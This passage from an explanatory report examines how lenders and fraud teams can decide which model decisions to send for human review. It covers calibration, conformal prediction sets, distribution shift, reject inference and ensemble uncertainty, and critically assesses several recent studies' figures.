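The lender has to choose a scale for measuring how far a PD is from the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, PDs of 5% and 15% are equally far away in percentage points. But many scorecards use a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment, and on that scale 5% is as far from the cutoff as about 19%. A band of 20 scorecard points on either side therefore covers a wider range of PDs above the cutoff than below it.

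Distance from the cutoff is also only useful if the PDs are calibrated. Suppose the cutoff is 10% and a model's PDs are all half what they should be. Applicants whose true risk is 10% get a PD of 5%, which may be outside the review band. Meanwhile, the underwriters spend their time on applicants with a PD of 10%, who default at a rate of 20% and should be declined without review.

### Correcting the probabilities

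Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two common ways to calibrate a model after training. Both use held-out cases with known outcomes to learn how to convert the model's raw score into a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

PD = 1 / (1 + exp(*A* × score + *B*))

and chooses the *A* and *B* that best match the held-out outcomes. Isotonic regression assumes only that the PD never falls as the risk score rises. If five equal-sized score bands have default rates of 2%, 5%, 4%, 9% and 20%, the second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a PD of 4.5%.

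Platt scaling needs less data when the true curve is S-shaped but is biased when it isn't, according to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), while isotonic regression can follow any rising curve but tends to overfit small samples. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression also merges some neighboring scores into bands and gives everyone in a band the same probability of default (PD), so a review trigger can no longer rank them.

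Recalibrating a good model can make it worse. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five calibration methods to 21 types of model and measured the results by log-loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Platt scaling reduced log-loss by 9.75% on average but helped in only about half the tests. Isotonic regression slightly increased log-loss. Strong models such as CatBoost rarely gained from any method. Some of the harm may come from holding out cases for calibration, which leaves less data for training.

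Two less familiar methods, beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction, did best, each reducing log-loss by about 14% on average. Venn–Abers runs isotonic regression twice for each applicant, once assuming default and once assuming repayment. The gap between the two resulting probabilities of default is wide where there are few similar past cases, so it can serve as a rough uncertainty signal for human review.

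### Errors that cancel out

A model can be calibrated overall and still give every applicant the wrong probability of default (PD). Suppose 1,000 applicants have a PD of 10% and 100 of them default, but half belong to a group that defaults at 13% and half to a group that defaults at 7%. The lender treats all 1,000 as borderline when it should decline the first group and approve the second.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 loans from 2019 at a US online lending platform that made its decisions without human involvement. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables, which excluded race and gender. Their model was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. It also slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's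 own interest rates suggest the same errors, because at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

With a model like this, a review band around the cutoff would be centred too low for women and too high for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration, but US fair lending law forbids lenders from using them. Adding them would also have lowered approvals by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raised them by 1.5 points for women.

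Multicalibration is a more general remedy that aims for calibration within many overlapping subgroups. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that companies have made little use of it because existing methods need someone to list the subgroups by hand, scale badly and can make predictions worse in other ways. A lender can at least check calibration separately for groups it may lawfully treat differently, such as people with short and long credit histories, if each group has enough defaults.

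### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction gives a prediction set instead of a probability. The set contains every outcome that the method cannot rule out for a case at a chosen error level. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps, shown here with invented numbers.

1. The lender holds out 999 past loans that the model did not train on. Borrowers repaid 939 of them and defaulted on 60.
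2. It gives each loan a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits the outcome. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A borrower with a PD of 6% scores 0.06 if she repaid and 0.94 if she defaulted.
3. It chooses an error level α, say 10%, and sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest. The limit is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is the 900th. Suppose this is 0.22.
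4. For a new applicant, it tries out both outcomes. "Repays" has a nonconformity score equal to her PD, and "defaults" has a score of 1 minus her PD. Her prediction set contains every outcome that scores 0.22 or less.

An applicant with a probability of default (PD) of 6% gets a set containing only "repays", and one with a PD of 85% gets only "defaults". A PD of 40% gives an empty set, because the scores for "repays" (0.40) and "defaults" (0.60) are both above the limit. If the model were worse and the limit were 0.70, the same applicant's set would contain both outcomes. The lender automates the decision when the set contains exactly one outcome and sends the case to a person otherwise.

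### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of prediction sets will contain the true outcome. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, provided that the held-out loans and the new loan are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new loan's nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest.

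The guarantee does not apply to any particular applicant. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that it is an average over both new cases and repeated draws of the held-out sample, so coverage can be well above 90% for some kinds of people and well below it for others. They point out that some applied papers wrongly describe prediction sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A lender would make the same mistake by telling an applicant that there was a 90% chance her set was right.

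No method can guarantee the right coverage for every individual without further assumptions, but a lender can look for cases where coverage is poor. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a second model to predict which cases' sets will contain the true outcome. If that model predicts better than assuming 90% for everyone, coverage is uneven. Some versions of conformal prediction guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance, though Hullman and colleagues note that these need more data.

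Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a lender. A recession can break it, and so can selective labels, since the held-out data include only loans the lender granted. The coverage guarantee therefore does not extend to the kinds of applicants the lender used to reject, even if the economy stays the same.

It is also tempting to assume that 90% coverage means a 10% error rate among automated decisions. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show why it doesn't, and found that several earlier papers had used the wrong formula. A set containing both outcomes is always right and an empty set is always wrong. Suppose 1,000 applicants get prediction sets at a 10% error level, and 400 of the sets contain both outcomes and none are empty. All 100 errors must then be among the 600 automated cases, which gives an error rate of 16.7%. In general,

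error rate among automated cases = (α − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one outcome

### Separate limits for repayment and default

In the invented example, the 900 loans within the limit might include 897 of the 939 that borrowers repaid and only 3 of the 60 defaults. Overall coverage would be the promised 90%, but coverage among defaulters would be 5%. A method that missed every default could still reach 94% overall. Ordinary conformal prediction therefore tends to fail on the rarer outcome, which usually costs the lender most.

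Class-conditional, or Mondrian, conformal prediction fixes this by calculating a separate limit for each outcome. For the 939 repaid loans, the limit is the 846th smallest nonconformity score, say 0.14. For the 60 defaults, it is the 55th smallest, say 0.96. "Repays" now goes into the set when the PD is 14% or less, and "defaults" when it is 4% or more. The set will include the true outcome for about 90% of future defaulters and about 90% of future repayers.

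Applicants with a PD between 4% and 14% get a prediction set containing both outcomes and go to an underwriter, so the rule is again a score band. When the nonconformity score depends only on the PD, as here, conformal prediction adds no new information about the applicant. It does, however, offer a principled way to set the band's edges, so that only about 10% of defaulters fall below the lower edge and get automatic approval.

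But the edges don't depend on the cost of mistakes, and the cutoff may not lie between them. An applicant with a PD of 15% gets a set containing only "defaults", although 85 in 100 such applicants would repay. A lender with a cutoff of 10% is right to decline her, but the prediction set doesn't show that.

The separate limits also depend on far fewer cases. With 60 held-out defaults, coverage of future defaulters is typically within about 4 percentage points of the target, but it can miss by twice that. With fewer than nine held-out defaults, the method can reach 90% coverage only by putting "defaults" in every applicant's set.

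### Empty sets

Separate limits can also leave a gap between the two outcomes. If "repays" requires a PD of 6% or less and "defaults" requires 9% or more, an applicant with a PD of 7% gets an empty set. This happens when the model separates the outcomes well or the lender accepts a high error rate. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) tested per-class prediction sets on about 4.5 million simulated payments between accounts, of which roughly 0.1% were money laundering. The table gives the share of payments that would go to review at each target.

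| Target coverage | Simplest model: empty sets | Simplest model: both outcomes | Best model: empty sets | Best model: both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 95% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 5% |
| 99% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 12% |

Empty sets and sets with both outcomes never occur at the same target, because the two limits either overlap or leave a gap. The review rate is therefore lowest at a target somewhere in the middle. A bank that accepts more errors to relieve its reviewers may send them more cases. Only this pattern is worth relying on, because the study's figures aren't fully consistent. At the 80% target, for example, it reports that the simplest model covered 75.5% of legitimate payments, but only about 66% of all payments had "legitimate" in their set.

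A set with one outcome isn't always safe to act on automatically either. At the 90% target, the best model gave 14.56% of payments a set containing only "illicit". If about 0.1% of all payments really were illicit, fewer than 1 in 100 of the payments with that set would be, and a bank that automatically blocked them would mostly be blocking honest customers. Per-class coverage limits the share of legitimate payments that get the wrong set, but when nearly all payments are legitimate, even a small share of them far outnumbers the illicit ones.

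Researchers disagree about what to do with an empty set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the case is unlike the training data, and interpret a set with both outcomes as a sign of ambiguity. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) fills empty sets with the more likely outcome, so only sets with both outcomes go to review. If the nonconformity score uses only the predicted probability of default (PD), an empty set means only that the PD was too high to include "repays" and too low to include "defaults". A very unusual applicant can still get a PD of 1% and a set containing only "repays". Detecting her would require a nonconformity score that compares her file with past files.

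### A test on 15 datasets

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, July 2026) is the largest recent test of per-class prediction sets as a review trigger. It used 15 public datasets in which one outcome was rarer than the other, including credit defaults, card fraud and truck failures. The study ran seven types of model on each dataset, with three calibration settings and ten random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs, all with a target coverage of 90%.

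Ordinary conformal prediction covered only 30.5% of the rare cases on average, and under 1% of truck failures with some models. Using separate limits raised the average to 92.2%. This is strong evidence that ordinary conformal prediction is unsuitable for defaults or fraud. But a prediction set containing both outcomes counts as covering a rare case even though it doesn't show which outcome to expect, and the method with separate limits sent 38.3% of cases to review, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary method.

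The costs are harder to interpret. The researchers set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and of missing a rare case at 10. Their main comparison is with threshold tuning, which decides every case automatically using the cutoff these costs imply. The last column of the table below adds 0.5 per review to their reported costs.

| Method | Rare cases covered | Review rate | Reported cost per case | Cost with reviews at 0.5 |
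|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tuning | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary conformal | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.48 |
| Per-class conformal | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.33 |
| Cost-controlled per-class | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.38 |

The reported costs appear to leave out the cost of review. The cost-controlled version sends 71.9% of cases to a person, so at 0.5 per review, reviews would add 0.36 per case, far more than the reported total of 0.021. With reviews included, per-class conformal prediction costs about the same as threshold tuning, and the cost-controlled version costs more. The paper's formulas describe a single rule for when to send a case to a person, and the paper doesn't explain why the cost-controlled version sends so many more.

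On these figures, per-class conformal prediction beats threshold tuning only if a review costs less than about half as much as a false alarm. For a lender that forgoes £300 when it turns away a good borrower, the limit is about £150 per review. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, so the real limit is lower.

Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues do include the cost of reviews, at 0.5 each, and report a cost of 0.313 for the cost-controlled version and 0.510 for threshold tuning. But threshold tuning involves no reviews, so its cost should stay at 0.340 whatever a review costs. They do not explain the difference.

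The most relevant dataset for lenders covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22.1% of whom defaulted. Separate limits raised coverage of defaulters from 57.7% to 90.3%. With reviews at 0.5, the cost-controlled version reduced costs by 13.6% compared with threshold tuning. This saving is much smaller than the average figures suggest, and it depends on a reviewer who knows which customers will default. The paper gives no review rate for this dataset, so a bank could not work out how many staff it would need.

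The benchmark also doesn't include a plain score band around the cutoff with the same number of reviews, which is the comparison that would matter most to a lender. Its rule for reviewing cases where the model's top probability is low mostly selects cases with PDs near 50%. When missing a rare case costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%, so the decision is already clear in many of the cases that rule selects.

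The paper's account of calibration contradicts its own results. According to the text, isotonic regression made the prediction sets of random forests smaller and reduced reviews by 6.8 percentage points. But in the accompanying table, the review rate for random forests and a closely related model rises from 26.2% to 41.3% with isotonic regression. The rate also rises for the other models in the table, while Platt scaling barely changes it. The table is more believable because per-class sets depend only on how the model ranks cases. Platt scaling preserves that ranking, but isotonic regression creates ties, and when the cutoff for including an outcome falls on a tie, all the tied cases get the extra outcome in their prediction sets.

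### Manual review in credit and fraud studies

*Calibrated Credit Intelligence* (Nayak, 2026) combines calibration with a measure of epistemic uncertainty, using loan applications to the consumer lender Home Credit. The system includes a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Drawing several sets of weights and comparing their PDs gives a variance much like that of an ensemble. The system combines this network with a model made of decision trees and calibrates the result on applications made after those used for training. On a still later set of applications, the average gap between predicted and observed default rates was 0.015, compared with 0.021 for CatBoost. Nayak suggests sending the most uncertain applications to manual review but leaves testing this to future work, so the study doesn't show whether using the variance to select cases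 would catch errors that a score band would miss.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) comes closer to testing a working rule. In it, a bank approves payments with low fraud scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. Before automating a score band, the bank checks a random sample of past payments from that band. It calculates an upper limit on the band's error rate, adds an allowance for how old the checks are, and automates the band only if the total is below a preset maximum. Otherwise, analysts keep deciding those payments. This method measures things that conformal coverage does not, such as the share of automatically approved payments that turn out to be fraudulent.

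Deng simulated these checks on three public datasets, assuming that fraud patterns had not changed since the checks. The system could automate 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases. Analysts still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of all cases, because they also checked some of the automated ones. Too few checks delayed automation, and too many used up the time that automation was meant to save.

Applying the same method to loans would be harder. A bank can investigate a blocked payment to find out whether it was genuine, but a lender would have to grant some of the loans it meant to refuse to learn how often its automatic refusals are wrong.

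## Cases and conditions unlike the training data

An applicant, such as a beekeeper who earns a year's income in three months, may be unlike anyone the lender has lent to before. Conditions may also change for everyone, so that people with ordinary files default more often than the model predicts. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) makes a similar distinction between structural uncertainty, which comes from sparse history or missing observations, and contextual uncertainty, which comes from changes over time or factors the model leaves out.

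An underwriter can help with the beekeeper by asking for her accounts. But if a recession has made every probability of default (PD) too low, reviewing files one at a time is a poor remedy, and the lender needs to recalibrate or retrain the model. Either problem can occur without the other. One beekeeper barely changes the statistics of 10,000 applications. A lender that starts advertising to students may get a very different mix of applicants, even though each of them resembles hundreds of past borrowers.

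### Measuring how unusual an applicant is

A distance measure compares an applicant's file with past files. The lender first converts each characteristic to a common scale, usually the number of standard deviations from the average. It can't simply add up these numbers, because an applicant can be unusual without having any unusual characteristic. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by using the correlations between characteristics. For two characteristics with standardised values *z*₁ and *z*₂ and correlation ρ, the distance *D* is given by

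*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6 from the average applicant. Another applicant is just as old, but her credit history is 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average, perhaps because she recently moved to the country. Her distance is 4.7.

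Measuring an applicant's distance from the average past borrower works best when past borrowers form a single cluster around that average. If they form several clusters, such as salaried workers and farmers, a lender can instead use the applicant's average distance to the ten most similar past borrowers. Density measures estimate how densely past borrowers are grouped around the applicant, but this becomes difficult when files contain many characteristics.

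A model can be right about an unusual applicant. Someone with a very high income and no debts is far from most borrowers in the training data but is probably a safe customer. A distance measure also counts characteristics that have nothing to do with repayment, unless the developer removes them. It is therefore better at finding cases where the model has little evidence than cases where the decision is in doubt. Its main advantage over ensemble disagreement is that it still works when all the models extrapolate in the same way.

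### Measuring a change in the portfolio

Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their applicants have changed. They divide scores, or the values of one characteristic, into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band now with the share when they developed the model:

PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

The table shows an invented example.

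| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 600–639 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 640–679 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 680–719 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 720 and above | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. These limits are crude. Here the PSI indicates only a small change, even though the share of applicants in the lowest band has risen by half.

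*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses the objection that the population stability index (PSI) value a lender should treat as significant depends on the sample size and the number of bands. With ten equal bands and only 100 new applications, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 applications, it would almost never do so by chance. The PSI also becomes infinite if even one new applicant falls into a band that was empty during development.

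Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish old applications from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, the two groups look alike. Unlike the PSI, this method can detect changes in combinations of characteristics. The classifier's score for each applicant also shows how typical that applicant is of the new group. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) used this method to choose data for building models on loans from Lending Club, a US platform, and reported better results than with ordinary cross-validation or filtering by date.

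A lender can calculate all of these measures without waiting for loans to default, but they can't detect a change in default risk among applicants with the same characteristics. If the mix of applications stays the same, the PSI stays at zero even if more of them end in default.

### Tracking errors

A lender can detect that kind of change only by comparing its predictions with what happened. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, simulated this on about 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and tested it on each of the next nine years. They measured how well it ranked borrowers by risk using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted probability of default (PD) than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than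 guessing.

A model that was never updated had an average AUC of 0.608. Retraining it every year on the previous three years of loans raised this to 0.661. Yearly recalibration left the AUC at 0.608 but reduced the average gap between predicted and observed default rates from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points. A lender that only recalibrates can therefore place its review band more accurately, but the model will rank applicants no better.

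Rahman and Tabassum also tried updating the model only when its inputs had changed enough. They recalibrated it after moderate drift if its predicted probabilities of default were badly calibrated, and retrained it after severe drift. Over nine years, they retrained it once and recalibrated it twice, and its average AUC was 0.641. However, they chose the drift limits using the same nine years of data on which they tested the policy, and a lender wouldn't have that hindsight.

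The simulation also assumes that loan outcomes are known earlier than they would be in practice. Under yearly retraining, the model for 2015 trains on loans issued from 2012 to 2014, but a lender could not know in January whether a loan issued in December would default. A real lender would have to wait or use early signs of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first few months.

### The applicants a lender used to decline

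However long a lender waits, it never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. Because of this problem, called selective labels, it knows least about the kinds of applicants it used to turn away, who are the ones it would start approving if it loosened its cutoff or adopted a different model.

Rejected applicants can differ greatly from the borrowers whose repayment a lender can observe. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used Lending Club applications from 2009 to 2012, of which the platform accepted 9.1%, and credit card applications to Santander's Nordic consumer bank from 2011 to 2016, of which the bank accepted 35.2%. In the Lending Club data, the lowest credit score among accepted applicants was 662, while the median score among rejected applicants was 651. More than half of the rejected applicants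 therefore had a lower score than every borrower whose repayment the platform could observe.

A lender that uses a distance measure should compare new applicants with past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. If it compares them with all past applications, the kinds of people it used to decline will look familiar because it has seen many of them, even though it doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

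Human review can make it harder to correct for the missing outcomes of declined applicants. If a lender always follows its model, accepted and declined applicants with the same file should be equally risky. This stops being true when underwriters use information that the model lacks. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of applicants who pass the scorecard but are rejected by staff because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt. The remaining borrowers are safer than their files suggest, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of other people with the same file. A review trigger creates this situation by design, because it sends cases to people who can find out more. The lender can reduce this error by recording what reviewers found in a form that later models can use.

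### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference tries to estimate whether declined applicants would have repaid. One method, reclassification, scores them with a model trained on accepted loans, labels those with a high probability of default as defaults, and retrains the model on all applicants. This is circular, because any mistakes the first model makes about declined applicants become training data for the second. Another method, parcelling, assigns defaults within each score band at a rate the developer chooses, usually higher than the rate among accepted borrowers, so its accuracy depends on that choice.

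A third method reweights the accepted loans. If applicants of a certain type had an 80% chance of rejection, each accepted one counts as 5 applicants (1/(1 − 0.8)). Reweighting cannot help where the lender accepted nobody, as with Lending Club applicants who scored below 662.

Mancisidor and colleagues compared these methods with two new methods they developed, which consider both possible outcomes for every declined applicant. The table gives the AUC of each method. The first row is a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, trained only on accepted loans. "Fuzzy parcelling" is a version that counts each declined applicant partly as a default and partly as a repayment.

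| Method | Lending Club | Santander |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.628 | 0.739 |
| Reclassification | 0.578 | 0.642 |
| Fuzzy parcelling | 0.620 | 0.679 |
| Reweighting | 0.622 | 0.676 |
| Best new method | 0.636 | 0.743 |

The older methods all did worse than ignoring the declined applicants, but they also used a simpler type of model, logistic regression. The study didn't test logistic regression trained on accepted loans alone, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from reject inference. The new method's gain was small. All these tests used accepted loans, because the outcomes for declined applicants were unknown, so they can't show whether any method predicts better for those applicants.

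Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, which let them test on the full range of applicants. They found that testing only on accepted loans gives misleading results, and that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve a scorecard. Correcting the evaluation was more useful. Their evaluation method repeatedly draws plausible outcomes for declined applicants, based on prior estimates of their risk, and averages the model's performance over the draws. Using it to choose how many applicants to accept increased profit by about 8%.

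The most direct way for a lender to learn whether applicants it normally refuses would repay is to grant some of them loans. This costs money, so the lender should choose the loans it will learn the most from. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) compared several ways of choosing them, and in preliminary results the best was to pick applicants on whom a committee of models disagreed. Ensemble disagreement can therefore help a lender choose which of these loans to grant, as well as which applications to send for human review. If an underwriter declines a flagged applicant, the lender doesn't observe the repayment outcome it most needs.

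### A two-stage screen for unfamiliar applicants

Chen (2022), in *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence*, designed a credit model that uses an ensemble to detect unfamiliar applicants and then tries to decide their cases without an accurate probability of default (PD). The data came from Give Me Some Credit, a public competition dataset with ten characteristics per borrower, including age, income and number of late payments. In the first stage, ten small neural networks each estimate the applicant's PD. If the variance of their estimates is at most 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points), the system uses the average.

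To test this stage, Chen imitated a lender's past refusals. A first network "rejected" everyone whose predicted probability of default was above 50%, about 2% of the data, and Chen then trained the ensemble only on the rest. On new data, the ensemble flagged 5.4% of people, including 96.2% of those the first network would have rejected. Those people made up about a third of everyone flagged.

The result is good, but the test was easy because people with a PD above 50% are extreme, mostly due to many late payments. A real lender with a cutoff of 10% would also have refused many people who looked much like its borrowers. The experiment also measured only whether the ensemble recognised unfamiliar people, not whether its predictions for them were wrong.

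The second stage relies on some characteristics that should only increase risk. One applicant had been at least 90 days late 15 times. This was so rare that the networks' predictions for her differed too much. The system looked for a similar but safer file on which the predictions were close, and found one with 5 late payments and a PD of 61.2%. Her PD should be at least that high, so the lender could decline her. Another applicant had no late payments but 58 open loans and credit lines and 54 mortgages. More loans don't always mean more risk, so the system found no such bound and left the case to a person.

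When trained on the whole dataset, the ensemble flagged 3% of people. With a cutoff of 10%, the second stage could decide about 90% of these cases, leaving 0.3% of all cases for human review. With a cutoff of 50%, it left 89% of the flagged cases undecided.

The low review rate has a drawback. The second stage calculates only a minimum probability of default, so it can decline applicants but not approve them. Unfamiliar applicants are therefore either refused automatically or sent to human review, and the lender learns nothing about similar people from the refusals. The method also depends on correct assumptions about which characteristics increase risk, and Chen's list of these includes monthly income, apparently by mistake.

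### Detecting unfamiliar cases with boosted trees

Many lenders use boosted decision trees instead of neural networks. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, tested ensembles of these models on synthetic and real datasets. The ensembles detected anomalous inputs but did little to improve estimates of total uncertainty. This suggests that disagreement within an ensemble is mainly useful for finding unfamiliar applicants, and that lenders shouldn't expect it to reveal many more mistakes among ordinary ones. Malinin and colleagues also proposed a "virtual" ensemble, which compares the predictions of a single boosted model after different numbers of trees. This takes much less computation than training several complete models, but the members share most of their trees, so their predictions tend to differ less.

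*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) gives some evidence that ensembles become more useful as cases become less familiar. The researchers tested neural networks on unusual cases from the tails of a census dataset on incomes. Ensembles separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones better than a single model did. The advantage was clearest at low automation rates, so a lender that automates nearly all its decisions would gain less.

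### Prediction sets after a shift

When new cases stop resembling the held-out ones, the coverage of conformal prediction sets can fall without warning. The earlier lender reviews applicants with PDs between 4% and 14% because their sets contain both outcomes. In normal times, 600 of its 10,000 applicants would default, and 60 of these have a PD below 4%, so coverage of defaulters is 90%. A recession doubles defaults to 1,200, and 300 of these are among applicants with PDs below 4%, because even people with excellent records lose their jobs. Coverage of defaulters falls to 75%. If the applications look the same as before, the PDs and the review rate don't change.

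Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured such failures during the COVID-19 pandemic, using supply-chain records instead of loans. The eight tasks included predicting an order's payment terms, shipping conditions and sales office. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, used records from February to July to set the conformal limits for a target coverage of 90%, and tested the models on records from after July.

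The same disruption reduced coverage in all eight tasks, by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Coverage for payment terms fell from 90.8% to 13.7%, while coverage for sales offices stayed at 99.9%. In the tasks where coverage fell most, the prediction sets shrank, so the models became more confident as they became less accurate. A trigger based on set size would have sent fewer cases to review.

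Standard drift measures didn't distinguish the failures from the successes. The PSI and two other tests detected a shift in every task, but the size of the shift they measured had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. Lee counted any PSI above 0.002 as a shift, far below the usual 0.1, so its detection of a shift in every task matters less than the weak correlation. The best warning was how heavily a model relied on its most important input, which had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage across the eight tasks.

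Some of these failures were avoidable, because two of the worst models relied most on the sales document number, and almost all the numbers in the later data were new. A credit model shouldn't contain anything like an application number, but it might rely heavily on one bureau score, whose meaning could change if the bureau revised its formula. Lee excluded tasks with only two outcomes from the main analysis because their prediction sets behave differently, so the size of these failures is little guide to how large they would be for loans.

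Lee then tried adaptive conformal inference, which makes prediction sets larger after one misses the correct answer and smaller after one includes it. This restored much of the lost coverage, but in one of the worst tasks the sets grew to include 74–89% of the 459 possible answers. For a loan with two possible outcomes, the equivalent would be a set containing both outcomes for most applicants, which would send most applications to review. The method also requires quick feedback on whether each prediction was right, which is possible for some payments but not for loans.

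### Auditing an old model with new cases

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, take a small sample of recent cases with known outcomes, split it in two, and use the first part to train an audit model that predicts whether the old model's answer for a case will be right. Training the audit model is often easier than retraining the old model on so little data. The audit model can combine most of the signals a lender has, including the applicant's characteristics, the applicant's distance from the training data, and the disagreement among models in an ensemble.

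With two possible outcomes, if the old model predicts "repays" and the audit model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for "repays" and 30% for "defaults". The second part of the sample then sets the conformal limits for these probabilities. Another version keeps the old model's probabilities, groups cases by the audit model's confidence in them, and calibrates each group separately.

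The new sample is enough to restore average coverage without an audit model. The audit model is meant to spread that coverage more evenly. In a test on images of possible tumours, 90% of the images came from the hospital where the old model had trained and 10% from another hospital. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on images where the old model was unreliable. Retraining made the prediction sets too large for both easy and hard images. The audited sets had better coverage on the hard images than the ordinary ones and were about as small on average.

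Two of the paper's four authors work at the US bank Capital One, but its experiments used only synthetic data and images. A bank could try the method on card fraud, where it can investigate a few hundred recent payments. Loans are harder, because conditions may have changed again by the time the lender knows the outcomes of a recent sample. The sample would also include only loans the lender had granted, a problem known as selective labels.

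### A flooded queue or a quiet signal

When cases differ from the training data, a model's uncertainty signal can still rank them roughly by error while understating how large the errors are. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) shows this on seven engineering datasets. Under a severe shift, an ensemble's intervals were still generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they contained the true value only 60% of the time. A lender that reviewed a fixed number of the most uncertain cases could still use such a signal, but one that reviewed only cases whose uncertainty exceeded a fixed limit would miss many errors.

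Weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones, mostly achieved its target coverage on the cases it answered. It did so by abstaining on an average of 85% of the new cases. At a lender that normally reviews 10% of applications, this would mean more than eight times as many reviews, probably while staff were also busy with missed payments during the recession. Abstaining was often the right response, because many of the new cases lay outside the range of the old data. But having too few held-out cases can also cause frequent abstention, and on one small dataset the method abstained on 31% of cases even without a shift.

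When too many cases go to review, the problem is obvious, and the lender can respond by tightening its lending or limiting which cases are reviewed. An uncertainty signal that stays low when the model is wrong, as when disagreement fell on the slippery floor in the robotics experiment, is more dangerous because the review rate looks normal while errors pass through automatically. To notice this, a lender has to track defaults among the loans it approved without review, and check some unflagged applications by hand while it waits for those defaults to appear.

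## Signals from models that read documents, claims and photographs

Much of the evidence in an insurance claim or a mortgage application comes as letters, invoices, bank statements and photographs, and firms have begun to use language models to read it. *MortarBench* (2026), a test built on US mortgage files, found that standard models answered an underwriter's questions with low accuracy and that an agent designed around calibrated confidence did better. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), from an internship at Erste Bank, uses language models to check applications against lending guidelines. A firm that automates this work must still choose which answers a person should check, but it has no probability of default (PD) on which to base that choice.

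### Why a language model gives no ready-made probability

A credit model estimates how often similar borrowers default, but a language model learns to predict text. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one and continues. If an insurer asks whether to pay a claim for a burst pipe, the model might give the token "pay" a probability of 97%. That is the probability that "pay" comes next, given the claim file and any text the model has already written, not the share of such claims that the insurer ought to pay.

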